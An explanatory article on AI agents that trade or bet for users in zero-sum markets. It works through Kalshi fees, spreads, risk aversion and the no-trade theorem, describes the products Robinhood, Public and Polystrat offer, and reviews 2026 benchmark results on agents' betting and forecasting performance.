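# Should AI agents place bets and zero-sum trades for their users?

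## Zero-sum trades, prediction markets and the agents that trade in them

In a zero-sum trade, one side's gain in money equals the other side's loss. After the venue (the exchange, broker or bookmaker that handles the trade) takes its fee, the two sides together have less than they began with. Bets on football matches work this way, and so do most trades on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on whether a stated event will happen, such as an interest-rate cut, an election result or a team's victory. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) puts the sector's turnover for July 2026 at $50.6 billion, with 74.5% of it on Kalshi.

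During 2026 several companies began to offer AI agents that can trade with their users' money. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as placing orders, without a person approving each step. In a zero-sum trade, the user can expect to profit only if the agent has some advantage over the counterparty, meaning whoever takes the other side. Long-term saving needs no such advantage, so it helps to know what kind of trade the user has requested before asking whether the agent trades well.

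### A worked trade

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60% chance. Suppose an agent buys 100 "Yes" contracts at 60 cents each on whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The agent puts in $60. The seller puts in $40 and in effect holds 100 "No" contracts at 40 cents each. The venue holds the combined $100 and will pay all of it to whichever of them is right.

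| | Buyer ("Yes") | Seller ("No") | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts in | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Receives if rates fall | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Gain or loss before fees | +$40 | −$40 | $0 |
| Gain or loss after the buyer's fee | +$38.32 | −$40 | −$1.68 |
| Receives if rates do not fall | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Gain or loss before fees | −$60 | +$60 | $0 |
| Gain or loss after the buyer's fee | −$61.68 | +$60 | −$1.68 |

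The fee in the table is Kalshi's. InGame (2026), a trade site that compares venues' charges and also carries a Kalshi sign-up offer, gives the standard formula as 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract. Kalshi has filed the same formula with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. For 100 contracts at 60 cents, the fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.60 × 0.40, or $1.68. Sometimes the seller pays as well. According to Kalshi's *Fees* page, some markets have a charge for orders that wait for a match, due only if the order goes through. InGame puts that charge at a quarter of the usual one, which here would be 42 cents and would raise the joint loss to $2.10.

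Even these small amounts change the probability at which each side breaks even. The buyer has paid $61.68 for something worth either $100 or nothing, and so breaks even only if the true chance of a cut is 61.68%. A seller who pays the 42 cents breaks even at 59.58%. If the true chance is between those two figures, both sides should expect to lose money.

Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, charges a flat 2 cents a contract, according to InGame, or $2.00 on this trade. A flat fee takes the largest share of the price on long shots. On a 5-cent contract, 2 cents is 40% of the purchase price. Rounding can also cost an agent that splits a trade into many orders more than a person who places one. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* documentation, an ordinary customer's balance moves in whole cents, and the exchange evens out the rounding only within a single order. An agent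 that bought the same 100 contracts in 100 separate orders would pay 2 cents on each, or $2.00 in all.

Kalshi pays interest of between 3% and 4% a year on customers' balances, including money in open positions, according to InGame. Customers receive it whichever way they bet, and would receive it on idle cash too, so it gives nobody a reason to bet. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Kalshi's clearing house wants to let a few large traders post less than the full amount on some contracts. Those traders would deposit less in advance but owe just as much at the end, so trading on margin would not change what either side wins or loses.

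### Order books, makers and takers

Most of the large venues match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A maker posts an offer and waits for a taker to accept it. The taker pays the spread, which is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell.

If the best offer to buy "Yes" is 58 cents and the best offer to sell is 60, a taker who buys 100 contracts for $60 and sells them a second later gets back $58, before any fees. InGame reports spreads of 1 or 2 cents on busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more on obscure ones. The spread, which fee schedules don't list, can cost several times as much as the fee on an obscure market.

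Makers avoid the spread but face adverse selection, because the people who accept their offers tend to know more. How the two roles fare depends on the product. Parlays, contracts that pay only if several outcomes all come true, have favoured makers. Tupikova writes that parlay takers on Kalshi lose more than they win over time, and that makers who could work out how the outcomes move together had a durable advantage while they paid no fee. On 21 August 2026 Kalshi began charging parlay makers half the taker rate. An agent cannot always choose its role. InGame notes that Robinhood customers cannot post limit orders for event contracts, so every order there is effectively a taker's.

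Some venues use an automated market maker instead of the order book. This is a program with a pool of money that offers anyone a price set by a formula, and raises the price of "Yes" each time somebody buys it. The trader's counterparty is whoever funded the pool, and gains and losses still add up to zero before fees.

### Telling whether a trade is zero-sum

The most useful test is to ask who would pay the user if the trade went well. In an event contract, the money can come only from the counterparty. With a share, it can also come from the company, because a share is a claim on the company's earnings. Someone who keeps a share for twenty years collects dividends and part of the company's growth, and no other investor has to lose that money. The seller may also be content, having wanted cash for a house or a pension.

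Whether a trade is zero-sum depends as much on how long the user plans to hold the share as on what the user buys. If shares return an average of 7% a year, $1,000 of shares earns about 28 cents on each of the year's roughly 250 trading days. A single company's shares commonly move by 1% in a day, or $10 on the same $1,000, so the outcome of a one-day trade is almost entirely a transfer between buyer and seller. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (William Sharpe, 1991) makes the general point that, before costs, the average actively managed dollar must earn the same as the market, so one active trader can beat the market only if another falls short.

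The instructions that brokers suggest to customers fall on both sides of this line. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives buying $200 of Ford stock as an example of a simple request. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests buying $100 of a stock whenever its price drops by 2% in a day, and rebalancing a portfolio to fixed proportions. The table sorts some requests like these, with a few details added where the answer depends on them.

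| What the user asks for | Who would pay the gain | Zero-sum before fees? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $200 of Ford stock and keep it for years | Mostly the company, out of earnings | No |
| Rebalance long-term holdings to 20% and 80% | Mostly the companies; the aim is to control risk | No |
| Buy a share after a 2% drop and sell it on the rebound | Almost entirely other traders | Very nearly |
| Buy 100 "Yes" contracts on a rate cut | The counterparty | Yes |
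| Bet on a cryptocurrency's price through a futures contract | The counterparty | Yes |
| Buy "Yes" contracts on rain to cover lost takings | The counterparty, when the user has lost money elsewhere | Yes in money, though both sides can be better off |

Futures belong in the table because the same customers will soon be able to trade them. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced plans for perpetual futures, which track a price and have no expiry date, and for contracts on companies' reported results. Cryptocurrency bought outright is harder to classify. A coin that pays no income resembles the short-term share trade however long it is held, because the holder can make money only if a later buyer pays more.

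A trade can also affect people who take no part in it, for instance by making the market price a better forecast for anyone who reads it. The two traders do not receive that benefit, so it does not change the sum of their gains and losses.

### What a fair bet costs

A bet that breaks even on average can still leave the person who makes it worse off, because losing a dollar usually hurts more than gaining one helps. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $500 to $1,000 matters as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

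Someone with $1,000 who stakes $200 on a fair coin ends up with either $1,200 or $800, which averages $1,000. If their utility is logarithmic, their expected utility is the average of the logarithms of those two sums. This equals the utility of having √(1,200 × 800), or about $980, for certain, so the bet leaves them as badly off as losing about $20. To make up for the risk, they would have to win about 55% of the time.

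The cost of the risk is roughly the square of the stake divided by twice the person's wealth, so a $20 bet by the same person costs only 20 cents. The fee and the spread matter far more than the risk when the stake is small, but the risk dominates when the stake is large, and an agent that counts only expected dollars will miss it. If the counterparty also has $1,000 and the same attitude to risk, the $200 coin toss costs that person $20 too, so before the toss it is a bad bet for both of them, even though the money sums to zero.

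### Hedges and paid entertainment

The same reasoning in reverse explains why a zero-sum trade can benefit both sides. A hedge is a trade that pays out when the user has lost money elsewhere. For example, an ice-cream seller has $1,000 and will lose $400 if it rains on the day of a festival, which has a 40% chance of happening. Her average outcome is $840, but if she has logarithmic utility, the risk makes her position worth only about $815 to her.

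Suppose she buys 400 "rain" contracts at 42 cents, 2 cents more than they are worth on average. She pays $168 and a fee of just under $7. If it stays dry, she has about $825. If it rains, she loses $400 on ice cream, collects $400 on the contracts, and again has about $825. She has given up about $15 in expected money and gained the equivalent of $10 in well-being. The counterparty expects to make $8, and the risk of losing $232 hardly matters to a trading firm with millions in capital. Both are glad they traded, even though together they have lost exactly the venue's fee on the trade.

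Kalshi relies heavily on hedging to answer critics who regard prediction markets as gambling, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Blanket, an independent tool that directs small businesses to Kalshi contracts that might offset their risks. But at a panel that Brookings (2026) hosted, one speaker, Lazarus, distinguished institutional hedging from pure speculation and said that, measured in dollars, today's markets are "a venue for rampant speculation and gambling". Kalshi has also pursued hedgers much larger than small businesses. O'Boyle (2026) reports that in February Kalshi offered fee rebates to sportsbooks that lay off risk on its exchange in single orders of at least 300,000 contracts.

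The dispute about the whole market matters less to one user's request than a few facts about the user. The user must face a loss that the trade would offset, and the trade must not be bigger than that loss. If the ice-cream seller had bought 4,000 contracts, she would have been betting on rain. The contract's terms must also match the loss, since a contract that settles on rainfall at the airport may pay nothing on a day when the festival gets soaked. An agent can ask about this before it places an order. If the user cannot name the loss, the trade is speculation, and Kalshi warns in its member agreement that trading event contracts is "a highly speculative activity".

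Entertainment is the remaining respectable reason to take a bet with a negative expected return. Someone who stakes $20 on a match, at odds that cost them a dollar or two on average, has bought an exciting evening for less than the price of a cinema ticket. Tupikova suggests that demand for parlays comes from this sort of preference, for a small stake at long odds, rather than from hedging.

Handing the bet to an agent weakens the argument. Roberts reports that Robinhood pitches its agents as able to "look for opportunities while you sleep", and few people would pay for entertainment they intended to sleep through. Users may still get some of the fun. *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026) describes an agent for people who want a stake in topics they care about without having to watch the market, and Olas, the project behind it, invites them to share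 their wins with friends. But if an agent makes hundreds of trades that nobody looks at, only profit can justify them.

### Why anyone is on the other side

Two sensible people have no obvious reason to trade against each other on a forecast if neither is hedging or betting for fun. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, formalizes this puzzle in what economists call the no-trade theorem. The theorem applies to traders who are rational and risk-averse, agree on how to interpret any evidence, and have already traded until no further deal would suit all of them. If some of them then receive private information, that information cannot lead them to trade, provided it is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed deal acceptable (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

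Suppose Ann and Ben start from the same probability and interpret evidence the same way. Ann offers to buy "Yes" contracts from Ben at 65 cents. She has probably seen something favourable, so Ben should raise his estimate before he answers. If he is still willing to sell, Ann should infer that he has seen something unfavourable and lower hers. Once both have taken account of what the other's willingness implies, Ann's expected gain is Ben's expected loss, so no price gives both of them a positive expected gain. A risk-averse person would decline a bet with an expected gain of zero or less, so at least one of them will refuse the trade.

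People trade in enormous volume, so some of the assumptions must fail. The assumption about the starting point fails for the ice-cream seller, who has a risk that someone else can bear more easily, and for anyone who sells shares to pay a bill. The assumption that everyone interprets evidence alike fails whenever two people draw different conclusions from the same opinion poll. The assumption of rationality fails when a trader overrates their own judgement and doesn't revise it when somebody eagerly takes the other side. A second trader who has noticed this has a good reason to accept the trade. Some people also bet at a loss because they enjoy betting.

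The theorem also fails when outside money enters the market, and prediction markets have had a good deal of it. InGame lists a rebate that Polymarket's US exchange pays to makers and a sign-up bonus at Kalshi, and users who run Polystrat can earn rewards in Olas' crypto token. With a subsidy, traders as a group can come out ahead, but that profit comes from whoever funds the subsidy and lasts only as long as the funding.

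The theorem gives agents a sensible default, which is to accept a price only when they have some explanation for why another party would offer it. The other party may be paying to shed a risk, betting for pleasure, or misjudging the evidence in a way the agent can identify. If none of these applies, the most likely explanation is that the other party knows something the agent doesn't, and the agent should decline the offer. A gap between a model's estimate of 70% and a market price of 60% is not enough of an explanation, because either number could be the wrong one.

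### How much the agent decides

Users can delegate more or less of a trade to an agent. An agent that only advises finds a contract, explains it and perhaps recommends a stake, and the user places the order. With per-order approval, the agent prepares each trade and waits for the user to approve it. With standing authority, the user gives permission once and the agent then places many trades without asking again. Companies now sell all three arrangements, sometimes within one product.

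Blanket only gives advice, since it cannot place trades. Pearl Connect, which Olas released in August 2026, has little more autonomy. CFOtech US describes it as a co-pilot that works within a session the user directs and does not trade on its own.

Robinhood's products involve both approval and standing authority. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice to its trading system through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. The agent can trade only from a separate account that the customer funds, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, according to Robinhood's overview. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At launch, the agents could trade only shares, with event contracts "coming soon".

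Robinhood said at the launch that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". It explains in its overview that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. One sentence typed into a chat window can therefore replace approval of each order with standing authority to trade, and the customer may not think of that sentence as a legal or financial decision.

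On 29 September 2026 the company followed with Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app and need no technical skill. Customers name an agent, pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, limit how much it can trade at a time, and type instructions in plain English. Roberts writes that users can opt for a confirmation before each transaction, but according to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default, so customers may want to check the setting. The page's risk disclosures cover options and cryptocurrency but do not mention event contracts, so these agents may not be able to trade them.

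The customer also pays for the agent's use of AI models. Robinhood planned to offer OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and to charge the standard rate for the text that other models process. Its executives expect the cost to be negligible for most transactions, Roberts reports, though a strategy that needs a lot of research could cost more. In a zero-sum trade, this is another fee. On the $60 purchase of event contracts, 60 cents of model use would raise the buyer's break-even probability from 61.68% to 62.28%.

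Demand seems real. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents by late September, and Roberts cites a company figure of nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is around 200 per account, so the count probably includes much more than completed trades. Roberts also names eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect outside agents.

Among mainstream US brokers, Public, an investing app based in New York, has gone furthest in connecting agents to prediction markets. Public (2026) announced AI Agents for Prediction Markets on 24 September, with Kalshi supplying the contracts and handling the trades. The language model has a limited role. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that the user describes a strategy, the software turns it into a visual plan with fixed rules, and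 the user approves the plan. The plan then runs as ordinary code and cannot trade outside the conditions the user chose. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* describes the company's earlier agents in much the same way.

This is standing authority with very little discretion. A rule such as "buy 'Yes' on a rate cut if the price falls below 55 cents" is carried out as the user approved it, repeatedly if necessary, with no further judgement. If the price has dropped to 50 cents because the central bank's chair has just ruled out a cut, the rule still triggers a purchase from people who heard the speech. Any advantage over the counterparty has to be in the rule from the start. Public's terms require users to monitor their active agents and take immediate action to limit losses.

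Polystrat, which Olas released on 9 February 2026, goes to the other extreme. The user funds the agent by card or in cryptocurrency, sets a broad goal, and leaves it to choose markets and place trades around the clock on Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain. Users can write a strategy in plain English or start with the default, which Olas labels "risky". The agent runs on the user's own computer, keeps a log of its activity, and works within permissions the user grants. Olas aims it at people who trade in amounts of up to about $100 and find prediction markets off-putting, a group it estimates at roughly a quarter of Polymarket's participants. The launch post gives no trading results.

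## Does the agent win? Results from betting and trading tests

An agent has an edge if its expected profit per dollar staked is above zero after all costs. Four research teams tested agents for an edge in 2026, using real money, recorded prices or the odds on upcoming matches. Nearly all agents built on models from early 2026 or before lost money. In a test on that summer's football World Cup, three of four newer agents made a profit, but betting on every favourite made more. Luck could explain all of these profits. During the same year, AI systems caught up with professional forecasters in contests where nobody has to beat a market price or pay a fee, so current agents may be better than the early losses suggest.

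### How many bets separate skill from luck

If an agent buys contracts that cost 50 cents each, including fees, on events that have a true 52% chance of happening, it makes an average of 2 cents per contract, a 4% edge. But each contract wins or loses 50 cents, 25 times the average profit, so the result of a single bet depends far more on luck than on skill.

Luck averages out slowly. The typical gap between an agent's average result and its long-run average, called the standard error, is about 50 cents divided by the square root of the number of bets. After 100 bets it is 5 cents, so an agent with a real advantage of 2 cents per bet will have lost money nearly a third of the time.

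Statisticians usually check whether a 95% interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, excludes zero. If the agent's average equals its true value of 2 cents, the interval excludes zero once 1.96 × 50/√n falls below 2, where n is the number of bets. This takes about 2,400 bets. With that many bets, the agent has only a 50% chance of passing, because its average is as likely to land below the true value as above it. An 80% chance takes about 4,900 bets.

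| True profit per 50-cent contract | Edge | Bets for an even chance of passing | Bets for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2% | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 2 cents | 4% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 5 cents | 10% | 380 | 780 |
| 10 cents | 20% | 90 | 190 |

The arithmetic is nearly the same for losses. About a hundred bets are enough to show that an agent is losing 10 cents a contract, so a short test can expose a bad agent but can rarely confirm a slightly good one. At five bets a day, the 2,400 bets needed to confirm a slightly good agent would take 16 months. AI companies replace their models faster than that, so a user who waited for proof could end up with results for a model that is no longer sold.

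The calculation also assumes that the bets are equal in size and independent, but bets on the temperature in neighbouring cities tend to win or lose together. If bets come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results within each group, three bets provide as much information as one independent bet, and the number of bets needed rises from 2,400 to 7,200.

### A season against the bookmakers

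*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The simulation then settles the bets and releases the results and player statistics. The agent has match records going back to 1993 and can write code to build forecasting models, but it cannot go online. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

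The researchers ran five models five times each and reported results as if each run had begun with £100,000.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
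| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit, and six ended with nothing left.

The bookmakers' margin accounts for part of this. Their odds imply probabilities that add up to about 105.3%, so an agent whose estimates matched theirs would lose about 5 pence on every pound it staked. If it staked 1.6 times its starting money over the season, it would lose 8% of that money, about as much as GPT-5.4 did. Kalshi's fee on a 60-cent contract is 2.8% of the stake, before the spread, so a heavily traded contract there is somewhat easier to profit from.

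All five agents' forecasts were also worse than the bookmakers' odds. Grady and colleagues compared the two on the bets each agent chose, using log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 trailed by 0.016 and Kimi K2.5 by 0.080. An agent that bets on worse probabilities than the market's will usually lose even when betting is free.

Newly promoted clubs caused much of the trouble. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the agents' data contained no Premier League matches for the club, and their statistical models rated bets as good value when they were not. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for such teams. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 described its apparent edge on a Burnley match as implausible but followed its model anyway, with no explanation for why the bookmakers would offer such a good price.

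Other failures had little to do with football. In eight runs the agent declared the season over before it ended. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets, never managed to use it, and then accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. In one run GPT-5.4 more sensibly concluded from its results that it could not beat the market, and it placed penny bets for the rest of the season. A user's agent that reached the same conclusion could stop betting altogether.

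Expert guidance might have improved the results. People with experience at quantitative betting funds wrote a 52-point checklist of good practice, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 26.5% on it. The same model earned better returns in three further runs when the researchers gave it the checklist. Giving it more than 30 research papers, or running it in Anthropic's Claude Code software, did not help. A developer who knows betting could probably do better than these results suggest, but a customer who types a sentence of instructions into an app does not supply that knowledge.

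Another weakness of replaying a past season is that a model may have memorized the scores. During one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City. The researchers had told the agents to bet only by rule and found no sign that any of them cheated. Memorized scores could only have improved the agents' results, so they do not undermine the finding that the agents lost. They would be a serious concern if a newer model made a profit on the same season.

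At 115 bets a season, GPT-5.4 would need about 21 seasons to reach 2,400 bets. The five runs can't replace additional seasons because they all covered the same matches. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 gained 34% in its best run, but this is weak evidence of skill because it lost 33% in its worst.

### Real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

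*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its positions. It could then search the web, make notes and trade in 29 series of contracts the researchers had picked. It could hold at most 15% of its account in any one market. From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market on the exchange.

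| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket | Settled Polymarket positions that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 361 | −16.0% | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20, a test version (xAI) | 424 | −20.0% | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 452 | −20.5% | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 886 | −25.9% | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 664 | −30.5% | −1.81% | 14.3% |
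| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 129 | −30.8% | 0% | no trades |

All six models lost heavily on Kalshi, and they lost in both the first 34 days and the remaining 23. Together they held 700 positions until the outcome was known, but this is too few for firm conclusions because many of the positions were likely to win or lose together. Between 71% and 97% of each model's positions concerned the weather. On 11 February, Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account in under six hours when several related positions fell in value at once.

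Losses this large and consistent are still good evidence that these agents had no edge with these instructions and contracts. The ranking of the agents is much less reliable. Grok 4.20 led after 34 days with a loss of 4.4%, then lost about 16% of what it had left.

Trading costs must also have reduced the agents' returns. The agents were takers in every trade, so they paid the spread, which Zhang and colleagues put at often 2 to 5 cents. They also closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, which meant paying trading costs a second time. Under Kalshi's standard formula, buying a 50-cent contract and selling it again costs about 1.75 cents in fees each way. With a 2-cent spread, the round trip costs about 5.5 cents, or 11% of the price, whether or not the agent's prediction is right. More research did not offset these costs, as the researchers found no link between an agent's returns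 and the number of searches it ran or the amount of text it processed.

Losses on Polymarket were far smaller, averaging 1.1%. The researchers report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but their own account values imply a loss of about 12%, with the average account falling from about $8,620 on 14 February to $7,605 on 9 March. That is still much larger than the Polymarket loss. The agents may have chosen better markets on Polymarket or got better prices, and the data are not enough to tell which. They may also have put less money at risk there; Grok 4.20, for example, made only 18 trades in four weeks.

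Four newer models joined for the last three days, trading with simulated money. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. The researchers acknowledge that three days are too few to show anything. Simulated orders also always go through, while real ones often fail because nobody will trade at that price.

A test of an older, weaker model shows how much a trader can lose just by trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the recorded order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering Bitcoin's price, New York's temperature and American football. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a very small OpenAI model, and started each event with $1,000. It lost $110.62 in all, or 2.77%, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13.

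However, the language model traded 2,077 contracts, 25 times as many as the random program's 83, although its instructions were to be conservative because the fees were high. The model lost 5.3 cents per contract and the random program lost 6.2 cents, so the model's choices were barely better than random ones.

A mechanical rule did better on the same data. It bought contracts when their price fell unusually far below the recent average, sold when it rose unusually far above, and mostly posted its own offers instead of accepting other traders' offers. It made $66.68, but $64.10 of that came from the Bitcoin event. One good result in four events is not enough to recommend the rule, but it suggests that a trader can greatly cut its costs by trading less and waiting for others to accept its price.

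### Forecasting as well as the market is not enough

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on matches whose results they could not have memorised. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode, all used through the ordinary consumer apps. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and decided whether to stake up to $100 of virtual money. The researchers settled the bets at published odds.

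They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. For a match with three possible outcomes, a forecaster who gives each a one-third chance always scores 0.667. Before Brazil played Norway, one agent gave Brazil 55%, the draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won, so the agent scored 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80², or 1.005.

Over the whole tournament, the market's average score was 0.4688, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.4705, Grok 0.4706, GPT-5.5 0.4729 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4828. No agent beat the market on this measure, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok were within 0.002 of it and did slightly better than it on log loss. A fair summary is that the best agents matched the market.

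The agents may have matched the market largely by reading the betting odds. The correlation between each agent's probabilities and the market's was between 0.97 and 0.99, and all four agents made the same top pick in 92% of matches. Claude Opus 4.8 cited the odds in every forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited them in only 12% of its forecasts but still came close to them, so some of the agreement could come from the same team news and statistics that bettors use.

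An agent can forecast well by agreeing with the market, but it can make money betting only if it disagrees with the price and is right. If an event has a 70% chance, the agent estimates 70%, and the contract costs 70 cents, the forecast is perfect, but the buyer can expect to lose the fee of about 1.5 cents.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
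| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | −4% to +25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | −20% to +36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | −12% to +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | −45% to +9% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | −4% to +24% |

The intervals are estimated from each bettor's hit rate and return, as if all its bets had the same size and odds. Uneven stakes would widen them. Every interval includes zero, so luck could explain both Grok's profit and Claude Opus 4.8's loss.

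As the last row shows, most of Grok's success came from backing favourites, which did unusually well at this World Cup. Those that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, so anyone who kept backing favourites made money. Grok bet against the market's favourite only five times in 104 bets and earned almost the same return as the simple rule of always backing the favourite, which needs no AI. Both would probably have lost money at a tournament with more upsets.

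Claude Opus 4.8 had the best Brier score of the four agents and the worst betting record. It bet against the favourite 58% of the time, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. In Ding and colleagues' figures, Grok made a 33% return on its five bets against the market, which contradicts their conclusion that such bets lost money for every agent. Five bets are far too few to be evidence either way.

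The test favored the agents in at least one way. For the knockout matches, the researchers used bookmakers' opening odds, while the agents searched for news until about a day before kick-off. Having later information than the bookmakers had when they set those odds should have given the agents an advantage. In a real market, they would have had to bet at the updated odds.

### Level with professional forecasters

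The strongest evidence that agents are improving comes from forecasting contests. FutureEval, a series run by the forecasting site Metaculus, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots are AI agents, typically a leading language model and a program that guides it through a long research process.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer round. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93% of the time. The summer result implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so it doesn't show which side is better, but it does rule out a gap like the one in 2025.

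Most bots are not that good. A team made up of all 274 entrants scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The results of the ten best bots are weak evidence of how an agent that a user sets up in an afternoon would perform.

Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's own test, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best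 human forecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much the ForecastBench result means, arguing that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or merely repackage market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants a good forecast, but it matters more than anything else to a bettor, because a copy of the market price has no edge however accurate it is. The near-perfect correlations in the World Cup test suggest that the worry is reasonable.

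Even a system that reasons for itself may struggle to profit from its forecasting skill. Contests reward a correct forecast even if everyone else made it too, and they don't deduct the cost of research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried a commercial system from FutureSearch that took five minutes and charged $8 to answer one question. An agent with a 4% edge would have to stake $200 on that answer to recover the $8. Someone who bets $20 at a time could not use the system profitably even if its forecasts were excellent.

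The agents' opponents are improving too. A professional trading firm can rent the same models as a retail customer and add better data and faster connections. If everyone's forecasts improve by the same amount, prices become more accurate and nobody gains an edge. The contests show that losses by GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026 are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but they don't show whether current models would win.

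### Reports of large profits

Some people say their agents already win. At a prediction-market conference, one founder told Alexander an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rose or fell, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes them but gives no audited accounts.

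The Kalshi story is harder to dismiss as luck than it may look. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000. If bets are fair on average, a gambler has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, however they size their bets, and fees lower the chance further. Such a record would be overwhelming evidence of skill if it came from a single trader chosen in advance.

Alexander did not pick the founder in advance, though. If a million people with no skill gambled for a jackpot of this size, up to 17 of them could succeed, and the winners would be much more likely than the losers to start companies and speak at conferences. It would help to see the full account history, including later deposits and any other accounts that failed. A record built from $35 may also depend on small markets, where few people will take the other side, so a user with $50,000 might not be able to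 repeat it.

Sheng and colleagues (2026) found higher returns at hedge funds that use generative AI. This suggests that language models can help skilled investors, but these funds employ analysts who decide which questions to ask, check the answers and control the risk. A retail customer with an autonomous agent has little of this support and may be trading against such funds.

The published figures for agents that retail customers can buy often come from the seller. Olas, for example, has publicised Polystrat's best single trade and the share of its agents that are in profit, but neither figure gives the average return.

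An agent can make a spectacular trade without any skill. A contract bought at 5 cents returns 1,900% if it pays out. An agent that buys 100 different contracts at that price, when the price is fair, can expect about five such wins and an overall loss after fees. A seller with more trades to choose from can show a more impressive one.

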